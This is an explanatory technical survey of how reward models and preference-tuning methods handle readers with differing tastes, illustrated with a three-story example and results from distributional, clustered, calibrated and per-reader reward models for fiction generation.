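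*StoryLens* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn reviews by 780 users of the book site Goodreads into reading profiles, then rewrote whole chapters of novels to suit those profiles. Reviews can cover plots and endings, but they are stated preferences, so they have the same weaknesses as surveys.

Paying one reader to choose between complete 3,000-word stories in 100 pairs would cost $800 to $2,000 at the $20 to $50 an hour that these readers earned. The stories contain 600,000 words in total, which would take about 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Methods for choosing the most informative pairs could reduce the number needed, though.

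## Distributional preference learning: predicting the spread of opinion

Learning each reader's taste takes many choices from every reader. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models, which need only the anonymous votes that a pooled reward model learns from. These models predict how good an output is on average and how widely opinions of it vary.

Distributional preference learning was proposed to deal with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data. For fiction, the most important hidden context is usually who made the choice. A reader's mood, an annotator's instructions and a moment of inattention also count.

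A pooled score follows the Borda count whatever the hidden context is, because the votes show only how often A beats B across all these influences combined. The resulting ranking can contradict the majority's first choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank three colors blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets seven pairwise wins and blue gets six, so a pooled score puts red first, although most people like blue best.

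### How strong preferences get lost

Suppose 60% of readers prefer a safe story to a polarizing one by 2 units, and 40% prefer the polarizing story by 4. If each reader votes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, a reader with a preference of 2 votes for the favorite 88% of the time, and a reader with a preference of 4 does so 98% of the time. The safe story's share of the vote is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

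The polarizing story gets 46.4% of the votes against the other story's 53.6%, so it trails by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14, in the pooled score. But its mean value is higher, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4.

Doubling the strength of a preference makes a reader only 10 percentage points more likely to vote for their favorite. Even if the 40% preferred the polarizing story by 100 units, the safe story would still win 52.8% of the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so their votes lead the chatbot to omit information that matters enormously to a few.

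Averaging values assumes that a unit means the same thing for every reader. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of one unit means that a reader picks the favorite 73% of the time, so the unit measures how consistently someone chooses. A decisive reader with mild preferences can look like a hesitant reader with strong ones. Gölz and colleagues make readers comparable by assuming that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone votes with the same degree of randomness. The assumption matters here because if the 40% were twice as decisive as other readers, their lead of 4 would be worth only 2, and the safe story would have the higher mean value by 0.4.

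Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by their mean value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### Predicting a range of scores

They built two versions of a distributional reward model. The mean-and-variance version predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each output, and assumes that readers' values follow a bell curve. To predict a vote, it imagines drawing one value for A and another for B, independently, and asks how often A's is higher:

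P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. The histogram version instead uses a row of evenly spaced scores and predicts the share of readers, p_i, who would give the output each score:

P(A beats B) = Σ p_i(A) · p_j(B) over all i > j, plus ½ Σ p_i(A) · p_i(B)

The last term counts a tie as half a win. In both versions, the loss for a vote that A won is −log P(A beats B).

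These models can learn about spread because each output is compared with many others. Suppose the readers in the three-story example also vote on a weak story W, which each of them ranks just above their least favorite of the other three. S beats W every time because nobody ranks S last, but P beats W only half the time because half of the readers rank P last. A wide spread for P explains this, but no single score can, because a story with a single score that wins 45% of its contests against S should beat W almost every time.

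Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated options with values from 0 to 1. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8. Above 0.8, a hidden coin flip made an option worth either double its value or nothing, which left its average unchanged. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which ranks these divisive options alongside ones worth only 0.35 to 0.45. The distributional models correctly gave the divisive options a wide spread.

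The researchers also defined a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an output)

If r² is 1, everyone agrees on what each output is worth. The share of the variation that comes from hidden context is 1 − r². In the three-story example, r² is below 0.01 because the stories have nearly equal means while readers disagree sharply about P and Q.

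### The 2023 test on chatbot data

The main experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It used a 2022 collection of votes on chatbot answers, in which voters were told to choose the more helpful answer for half the votes and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward models' training data didn't include these instructions, so the instruction behind each vote was hidden context.

The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness votes alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness votes alone and 0.53 for the two together. The histogram version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their figures for the same votes were very different, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure.

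The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They scored answers either by the mean of the predicted values or by the 1% quantile, which only 1% of those values fall below.

| Model trained on both kinds of vote | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
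|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they used the mean, so predicting a spread did not help by itself. The improvement came from using the low quantile, which penalized answers that were helpful but harmful because they had a wide spread. It would penalize a daring story for the same reason.

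### Real disagreement or careless voting?

A wide spread can come from random choices as well as from differences in taste. If P were so long that people stopped reading and chose at random, it would win half its contests against both strong and weak opponents. The two camps of careful readers above produced almost the same pattern, with P winning 45% of its contests against S and 50% against W.

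*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes on a single pair reveal little about readers' preferences. An even split can mean that every reader wavers and answers at random, that two equal camps hold firm and opposite views, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires an answer. The data look identical in all three cases, and adding voters doesn't help if each person votes once.

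Asking each person the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement from random answers. If readers split evenly into two firm camps, two different readers disagree half the time, but each reader gives the same answer both times. If everyone answers at random, readers disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers half the time. The gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement, and a "no preference" button shows how many people have no view. Saravanan and colleagues checked this only on simulated votes. They also assume that the second answer depends on the reader's taste and not on the first answer. Readers who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make careless answers look like firm preferences.

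Votes on the three stories can't show which one is polarizing, even when readers vote carefully. Suppose 45% of readers prefer both P and Q to S, 55% prefer S to both, and each group splits evenly between P and Q. S still beats each rival by 55 to 45, and P and Q still tie. But 55% of readers now rank S first and 45% rank it last, so S is the most polarizing of the three. A histogram model can fit the votes perfectly under either account. Votes comparing these stories with W would show which account is right, provided the voters were paying attention.

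In the mean-and-variance version, votes also can't determine how large the spreads are, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. To fix this, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two coarse labels for each output, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one.

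Suppose 90% of readers call a safe story at least acceptable and 10% call it excellent, while 55% call a polarizing story at least acceptable and 45% call it excellent. If opinions are normally distributed and the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 1, both stories have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.4 for the safe story and 4 for the polarizing one.

Fang and colleagues took the labels from AI judges or another reward model instead of asking readers. With one training set, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 73.2% for a plain mean-and-variance model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of that gain may come from the judges' existing ability to recognize good answers. Also, a single verdict per answer provides little information about how readers differ.

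### What several votes per pair reveal

The best early evidence about real disagreement came from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers obtained the individual judgments behind two chatbot datasets whose makers had published only the combined results. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside cases where everyone's preference was slight, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

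Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed, often assigning more than one cause. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. One pair consisted of two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement came from individual preferences, not mistakes. This is their interpretation of the examples, since nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pair again.

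A Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority verdicts did not capture these divisions. On MultiPref, it gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed and 80% when they were divided. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66% but left them nearly equal.

Distributional models did somewhat better than ordinary ones at finding the divided pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The 2023 mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it picked the preferred answer only 53% and 57% of the time. A revised version, which also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, scored 0.62 and 0.58 and picked the preferred answer with normal accuracy. A histogram model trained on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65.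 Richer feedback therefore helped, but even the best model missed many divided pairs.

A bell curve is also the wrong shape for a divided audience. A bell curve for P peaks at the mean value, 0.475, although 95% of readers value P at either 0 or 1. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns random noise into a score in a series of small steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores, which can have several peaks because the model doesn't assume a shape in advance.

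To test how well the model predicted disagreement, they used a version trained on ratings instead of votes. It predicted more than one peak for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports similarly modest results, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance. Such predictions could help a developer find the more divisive stories in a large batch, but they are unreliable for any one story.

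### MixDPO and differences in strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, use a distribution in a different way, to represent how strongly people hold their preferences. MixDPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). Let Δ be how much more tuning has raised the log-probability of the winner than that of the loser. Ordinary DPO multiplies Δ by the same β for every vote. MixDPO learns a distribution of β and averages over it:

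Loss = −log(average of σ(β · Δ) over β)

A high β represents a person who chooses decisively, and a low β represents someone who hardly distinguishes between the two outputs. Economists have long used similar models of consumer choice.

MixDPO had mixed results. The researchers trained a small language model on PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from people with varied backgrounds and values. With ordinary DPO, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference tuning 51.1% of the time. With MixDPO, the figure was 59.6% or 62.3%, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. On the older helpfulness and harmlessness votes, the shape that had done best on PRISM reduced the figure from 69.3% to 58.2%. MixDPO added only about 2% to 10% to the training time.

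The model cannot represent opposite tastes, though. Because β is always positive, everyone in the model ranks the outputs in the same order, and people differ only in how reliably they follow that order. If the model ranks S above P, it has to treat a vote for P as a lapse by someone who mildly prefers S. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Once the model strongly favors S, the loss makes a vote for P change the model less than it would under a fixed β, because a low β already explains the vote. This helps if the voter was careless, but it also reduces the influence of a devoted minority.

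### Low, average or high?

Suppose a developer has reliable histograms for the three stories. The developer still has to decide what the generator should maximize. A low quantile avoids offending anyone, the mean serves readers on average, and a high quantile seeks out devoted readers. With the values from the three-story example, the scores are:

| Target | S | P | Preferred story |
|---|---|---|---|
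| 10% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | S |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.475 | S |
| 80% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | P |

Q has the same scores as P. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the quantile at level q is m + Φ⁻¹(q) · s, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. P has a higher quantile than S when q is above about 59%.

Cautious scoring has done better in published tests. Fang and colleagues got better results with lower quantiles when reward models picked the best of several answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, about the 34% quantile of a bell curve, and gained between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points. But Fang and colleagues measured quality with another single-score reward model, and Wang and colleagues used benchmarks with one correct choice per question, so neither test could detect answers that a few people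 loved and most others disliked.

A high quantile is also risky because it rewards any source of spread, including careless votes. Even with perfect histograms, a generator trained on the 80% quantile would write P or Q without knowing who was reading, so readers would be worse off on average than with S.

Letting each reader choose between P and Q would solve that problem. But a second story with exactly the same admirers as P would have the same histogram as Q, and offering it beside P would help nobody. The developer can't tell from the histograms which pair to offer.

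*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to solving this by replacing the spread with a small set of complete reward models. For each pair of outputs, A and B, the share of models that prefer A should match the share of voters who do. Such a set can represent a public in which P's admirers dislike Q. But if the votes are anonymous, it could equally well represent the public in which the same 45% of readers prefer both P and Q to S. To tell these publics apart, the developer needs to know which votes came from the same reader.

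## Separate reward heads for groups of readers

If each vote is labelled with the reader who cast it, a developer can group readers who vote alike and train a reward head for each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this approach in *MaxMin-RLHF*. (Chakraborty and the Chakrabarty who studied models trained on single authors are different people.) Their method trains one generator for everybody, and each training step aims to help the group that the generator currently serves worst.

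### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward head for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each voter to the head that best explains that voter's choices. To compare the heads, multiply together the probabilities that each one gave to the choices the voter actually made, and pick the largest product.
2. Refit each head with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, using only the votes of the readers assigned to it.

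Suppose a reader has voted three times. If one head gave the reader's choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, the product is 0.336. If another head gave them 30%, 50% and 70%, the product is 0.105, so the reader joins the first head's group. Refitting then changes the heads, and some readers fit a different head better. Assignment and refitting repeat until the groups stop changing. Nobody has to say in advance what the members of a group have in common.

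The generator's training comes next. At each step, the algorithm finds the average score that each head gives to the generator's current output. It picks the head with the lowest average and adjusts the generator to score higher on that head, with the usual KL penalty. The goal is to maximize

(lowest average score among the groups) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Taking the minimum means comparing scores from different heads, but the votes don't determine how these scores compare, as with HPSv3's scores for different prompts. Adding 5 to every score from one head can change which group counts as worst off. A developer has to give the heads a common zero, for example by subtracting from each head's scores that head's average score for the starting model's output.

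Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward model fits a group. With two groups, the bound is proportional to d(1 − η), where d is the difference between the groups' votes and η is the group's share of the voters. The bound is therefore nine times as large for a group with 10% of the voters as for one with 90%.

### Tests with simulated voters

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated voters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas no story can satisfy both the admirers of P and the admirers of Q.

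The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model. GPT-4 simulated 60 voters, 30 from each of two groups with different preferences, and the researchers ran the test with three such pairs. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every voter into the correct group. For one pair, the researchers also trained a single pooled reward model and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

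The researchers then trained generators and had GPT-4 compare the generators' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, based on each group's preferences. The table gives the win rates for the two groups, with the smaller group second where the sizes differ.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
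| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal groups, so the middle column is a fairer comparison than the last one, where pooling looks bad. In the middle column, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is mostly two or three points. None of the voters were people, and the test had only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points. The results all favor MaxMin-RLHF, but they are too imprecise to give a good estimate of the benefit's size.

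### Protecting the worst-off group can produce the same bland story

In the three-story example, suppose the generator writes S, P and Q in shares s, p and q. The admirers of P get an average value of 0.5s + p, and the admirers of Q get 0.5s + q. These add up to s + p + q, which is always 1, so the lower average can't exceed 0.5. Writing only S reaches that limit for both groups.

So does writing P and Q half the time each, but the readers who like S best break the tie. With two heads, those of them who prefer P to Q would join the admirers of P, and the rest would join the admirers of Q. S is then worth an average of 0.55 to each group, while P and Q are each worth 0.95 to one group and 0 to the other. The two groups' averages add up to 1.1s + 0.95(p + q), which is highest when the generator always writes S, so no other mix gives both groups 0.55. The two-head method, which is meant to protect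 minorities, therefore selects the same story as the pooled score.

The outcome changes if readers find S dull. If a second place is worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, S gives each group only 0.28, while an even mixture of P and Q gives each 0.46. A model trained for the worst-off group would then write P and Q equally often, whereas one trained on the pooled score would still write S. The mixture is better on average, although half of all stories would go to the readers who like them least. Training this way also requires heads that measure how much readers dislike S, and heads trained on votes learn this only indirectly, from how consistently people choose.

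Separate heads help far more when the output can differ by reader. Sending each reader whichever of P and Q they value more raises the mean value to 0.95, the same as when readers choose for themselves. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simpler example. Two equally common types of user prefer different responses, and each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the two responses has an average value of 0.5, but a system that knows each user's type can reach 1.

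The researchers also tested the idea on a matter of taste, using people's ratings of four coffees. The algorithm learned from one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used held-out ratings to measure how well it served each group. For the worst-served group, the best single mixture of coffees would have been worth 1.28 times as much as the result of a method that ignores groups. That ratio fell to 1.08 when the system could serve each group differently. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the stories a generator could write, but the test did use ratings from real people.

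### A set of scorers that votes like the public

Existing datasets often lack reader labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a way to train several reward models without these labels. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to one. For a pair of outputs A and B, let p be the share of people who prefer A, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward models that score A higher. The set of models is perfectly calibrated if p̂ equals p for every pair. Its error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over all pairs.

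Three reward models are enough for the three-story example. One ranks the stories P, S, Q and has a weight of 45%. Another ranks them Q, S, P and also has 45%. The last has 10%, puts S first and scores P and Q equally. S beats P with 45% + 10% = 55% of the weight, and beats Q with the same share. If a tie counts as half a vote, P and Q get 50% each. (The formal definition rules out ties, so strictly the last model would become two models with 5% each, one for each order of P and Q.)

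A small set also comes close in general. If we pick k people at random and weight their tastes equally, the share of them who prefer A in any pair varies around the true share p with a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error, averaged over pairs, is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one choice of k people must do that well. Twenty-five reward models are enough to get within about 10 percentage points on a typical pair (a squared error of 0.01), however many readers or stories there are.

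This proves that a good small set exists, but a developer can't observe people's tastes directly to copy them. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so the researchers build the set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the share of people who chose each output, rather than only on the majority's choice. They train each new model on the remaining error, and then readjust all the weights.

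They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair of outputs. Three contained human judgments of chatbot answers or summaries, and the fourth contained judgments from other reward models. For comparison, they calculated the lowest possible error for a single reward model that always assigns 100% to one output and 0% to the other. On a pair that splits people 55 to 45, such a model is off by at least 45 points. Sets of two to four models had a lower error than this minimum on all four datasets, and the gains leveled off at around six models.

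That standard is easy to meet, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a split vote, and it fits the votes in the three-story example exactly. The advantage of a calibrated set is that each member represents a definite taste, so a developer can train a separate generator on each one.

To see how much the models differed, the researchers compared which of 100 answers to the same prompt each one scored highest. The top answers differed in length, tone and emphasis. For a prompt about the hardest sport, one model scored an answer that included chess highest, while the first and fifth models had the same top answer. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the differences. They did not train a generator on each model's scores or test the method on fiction.

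### One scorer per request

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* suggests showing one output from each of the resulting generators, combining their outputs into a consensus answer, or using the generator that matches a preference the user has stated. For story writing and image generation, it particularly recommends picking one generator at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight.

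With the weights above, readers overall would get P 45% of the time, Q 45% and S 10%. This keeps the variety that tuning on a pooled score destroys, but it doesn't match stories to readers. A reader would get their favorite 41.5% of the time and their least favorite 45% of the time. The mean value is about 0.48, lower than the 0.55 from always writing S.

Random choice is much more useful when readers get a batch of stories. If an admirer of P asks for four stories, the chance that at least one is P is 1 − 0.55⁴, or about 91%. However, the reader then has to read or skim four stories, whereas comparing four images takes seconds.

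The votes also don't determine how often each story should appear. As with the distributional models, the same votes could also come from a public in which 45% of readers prefer both P and Q to S. A calibrated set for that public would write S 55% of the time instead of 10%, and P and Q 22.5% each. Both sets have zero error. The researchers acknowledge that developers cannot tell from votes on pairs how many people rank each output first, and say they would need richer data, such as rankings of several outputs.

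The method can also miss small minorities. Leaving out a taste shared by 1% of readers changes the predicted share for any pair by at most one percentage point, so it adds almost nothing to the error. A random set of 25 people would include nobody with that taste 78% of the time. The researchers also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the public unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. Removing them makes sense if they rate abusive answers highly, but in fiction they may simply represent readers with rare tastes.

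### How to draw the groups

Demographic groups are convenient because a service may know a user's age or country before the first vote, but they are weak guides to taste. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* cites evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership carries no information about preferences, serving the groups differently can't improve the worst-case guarantee. Serving them differently helps most when nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite. Experience with fiction may be a better guide than age, but even a relevant label can put people in the wrong group. The writing students in the study by Marco and colleagues, for example, were split between the two clusters.

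Grouping readers by their votes follows taste more directly, but each reader has to vote several times. Suppose two groups have opposite preferences, and readers choose as their group would 70% of the time. One vote is enough to assign a reader to the right group 70% of the time, five votes 84% and fifteen votes 95%. Only votes on pairs where the groups disagree help identify a reader's group. If the groups disagree on a third of pairs, a reader needs to make about 45 comparisons to supply fifteen useful votes.

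When each person casts few votes, it helps to form the groups and fit their rewards together, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compared this joint method with methods that first model every user separately and then cluster the models. The joint method produced more stable groups because it pools similar users' votes from the start. Separate scorers also need enough variety among the voters to be worthwhile. In *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model with several specialized parts had almost no advantage over a single network when there were 10 annotators, but a substantial one when there were 100.

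Clustering separates readers by whatever difference best predicts their votes, which may not be an interesting one. For example, two heads trained on stories could represent readers who like long stories and readers who like short ones. The developer also has to choose the number of heads. With two, an unusual reader joins whichever large group fits less badly, and the other members outvote that reader as they would in a pooled model.

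More heads would represent unusual readers better but leave less data for each head. Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the main error term for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of voters in that group. To get the same accuracy for a group with 1% of readers as for a group with 10%, a developer therefore needs ten times as many voters in total, unless it deliberately recruits members of the smaller group.

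*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes having an AI model predict each person's choices from a profile, then using a limited number of human votes to replace the predictions most likely to be wrong. People whose choices the model predicts poorly get extra weight. In the paper's main setting, correcting an error of a given size counts about 2.7 times as much for someone whose choices are predicted with an average squared error of 0.4 as for someone with 0.2. The developer can also give a chosen group a fixed bonus.

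With true votes for 20% of the comparisons, this method closed 75% to 86% of the gap in prediction quality between training only on AI guesses and training only on true votes. But the "true" votes came from invented people with synthetic preferences. The method relies on other AI models to estimate where the guesses are wrong, so fiction would be a harder test if the guesses are worst for readers with rare tastes.

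Readers can also belong to several groups at once. Someone may love crime fiction, dislike long descriptions and read mostly in a second language. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, and training a head for each combination would leave most heads with hardly any votes. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by keeping one mixture of outputs for each group. When a reader arrives, the algorithm combines the mixtures of all that reader's groups, then updates them with the reader's vote. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The developer still has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each reader belongs to.

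*PAL* (2024) instead lets each reader belong partly to several groups. The model learns a few shared prototypes, points that represent typical tastes, and describes each person by a set of weights on them that add up to one. In one version, the weighted average of the prototypes is the person's ideal point. This uses data efficiently, but an average can misrepresent someone with two distinct tastes. A reader who loves both P and Q would get an ideal point halfway between them. If the model places S there too, it will predict that the reader prefers S to both P and Q.

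### How the objectives compare

In their 2026 review, Halpern and colleagues treat the choice of objective as a decision about values that developers should make openly. They compare an output worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the public and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's values together ranks the first output higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A rule that protects the worst-off does too. These egalitarian rules favor broad approval over polarizing work, which is reasonable for a public service but can be a poor fit for a fiction generator.

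The review also covers maximal lotteries, which are mixtures of outputs that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head votes. They give the best possible worst-case guarantee when each person casts one anonymous vote, and they spread their choices over several outputs when majority preferences form a cycle. But if one output beats every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so in the three-story example it always chooses S.

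The table compares the methods using the original values. The camps are the readers who admire P, those who admire Q and those who like S best.

| Method | Stories written | Mean value | Average for the worst-off camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled score, very low β | S | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Worst-off of two groups | S | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Maximal lottery | S | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated set, one model per request | P 45%, Q 45%, S 10% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
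| Two heads, each used for its own readers | P or Q, by reader | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The first three methods use different ideas of fairness, but each chooses one policy for everybody, so every reader gets the same story. Only the last method uses information about who is reading.

The review describes clustering readers as the typical approach and calibrating a set of reward models as a way to avoid clustering. Four of its six authors also wrote *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards*, so this is not an outside assessment. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists combining diverse preferences as an open problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and its alternatives make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but it does not treat all of this work as settled practice.

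Halpern and colleagues find that if each person compares only one pair of outputs, no method can reliably tell which output an egalitarian rule should prefer. Two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what types of voter exist and how common each type is, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured. It can also help to ask people to pick the best of three outputs, or to record how long they take to choose, since that time can reflect how strong their preference is. But knowing that 45% of readers love P doesn't identify those readers, so a service still has to learn something about each reader to send P to the right people.

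## Reward models with a code for each reader, and the cost of filling it in

A reward head applies to a whole group of readers, whereas a reader code adjusts the shared reward model to one person. The developer trains the shared part once, using many readers, and then only has to find the few numbers that make up each new reader's code. The main example is PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They built it for chatbots, but nothing in the method is specific to chatbot answers.

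### A taste as a few weights

In PReF, reader u's score for a story x is a weighted sum:

r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Jφ_J(x)

Each φ is a reward function, shared by all readers, that scores the story on some quality, and the weights w_u are the reader's code. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the reader's scores for two stories to give the chance that the reader picks one over the other.

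Two shared functions are enough for the three-story example. The first scores P at 1, S at 0 and Q at −1. The second scores S at 1 and the others at 0. A reader with the code (3, 1) values P at 3, S at 1 and Q at −3, and so ranks them P, S, Q. The code (−3, 1) produces the order Q, S, P, and (0.5, 2) produces S, P, Q. In these terms, a pooled reward model gives every reader the same code.

Nobody has to name the functions in advance. The researchers start with a table that has a row for each reader and a column for each pair of outputs, with a 1 or a 0 showing which output the reader chose. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns, gives a first estimate of the codes and of how the outputs in each pair differ. The researchers train a small language model to predict those differences from the text, so that it can score new outputs.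 They then adjust the model and the codes together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Without the SVD step, results varied much more between training runs. In one experiment, GPT-4 examined the outputs at either end of each learned dimension and gave them labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs, and few datasets offer that. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own prompts, so their judgments didn't overlap. PReF therefore used an AI model to play the participants and collected 50 simulated votes per pair. LiteraryTaste has real people judging the same pairs, but only three readers for each pair.

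### Choosing the next question

For a new reader, the shared functions stay fixed and only the code has to be learned. Learning the code takes a logistic regression like the one in LiteraryTaste, but with six or eight weights instead of one for every number in an embedding.

Some pairs reveal much more about a reader than others. Let d = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between two stories on the shared functions. PReF keeps a record of what it has already asked:

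H = c·I + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs the reader has judged. For each pair, p is the predicted chance that the reader picks A, c is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. H is large in the directions of taste that earlier questions have covered. The next question is the pair with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, because its outcome depends most on what is still unknown.

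Suppose c is 0.1 and the reader hasn't answered any questions. The measure is 40 for P against Q and 20 for P against S, so PReF's first question compares P and Q. If the reader picks P, the estimated code moves from (0, 0) to about (1.3, 0). The measure then falls to 11.5 for P against Q and 12.9 for P against S, so the next question should involve S. Repeating the question about P and Q would never show how much the reader likes S, because P and Q have the same score on the second function.

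PReF can also generate a new pair of outputs for the reader to compare, placed at opposite ends of the direction in which its estimate of that reader is least certain. In a test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen by uncertainty were more useful than 40 chosen at random.

### Using the code to write

Once a reader's code is known, the developer can tailor outputs to that reader without changing the generator. In the simplest method, called best-of-N, the generator writes several outputs and the reader gets the one with the highest score for them. A more complex method uses the scores to adjust word choice during writing. In both cases, the developer prepares the shared functions once and mixes them differently for each reader.

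Best-of-N can only choose from what the generator writes. After tuning on the pooled score at β = 0.05, the generator in the three-story example writes P 1.7% of the time, so a batch of 16 stories has about a one in four chance of containing P, however well the service knows its reader. With the untuned starting model, the chance is over 99%.

Bayesian pairwise merging changes the generator itself. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The Missing Coefficients* and tested it on short stories, among other tasks. They tuned 16 copies of a small language model, each for a different quality of a story. The method uses a reader's choices to estimate a probability distribution over how much the reader cares about each quality. It then blends the copies' parameters, weighting each copy by the distribution's average for its quality. The method needs no training run for a new reader, and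 it blends the copies equally for someone who has made no choices.

The readers in the main test were seven characters played by an AI model, which made the choices and also judged the results. Leaving out ties, these simulated readers preferred stories from their own blend to stories from the equal blend 64.3% of the time after 100 choices and 76.1% after 500. There was already some gain after 10. Real readers would probably need more choices, because the researchers discarded ties and any choice that changed when they swapped the order of the two stories. In the only human check, one author judged outputs in the role of two imaginary readers.

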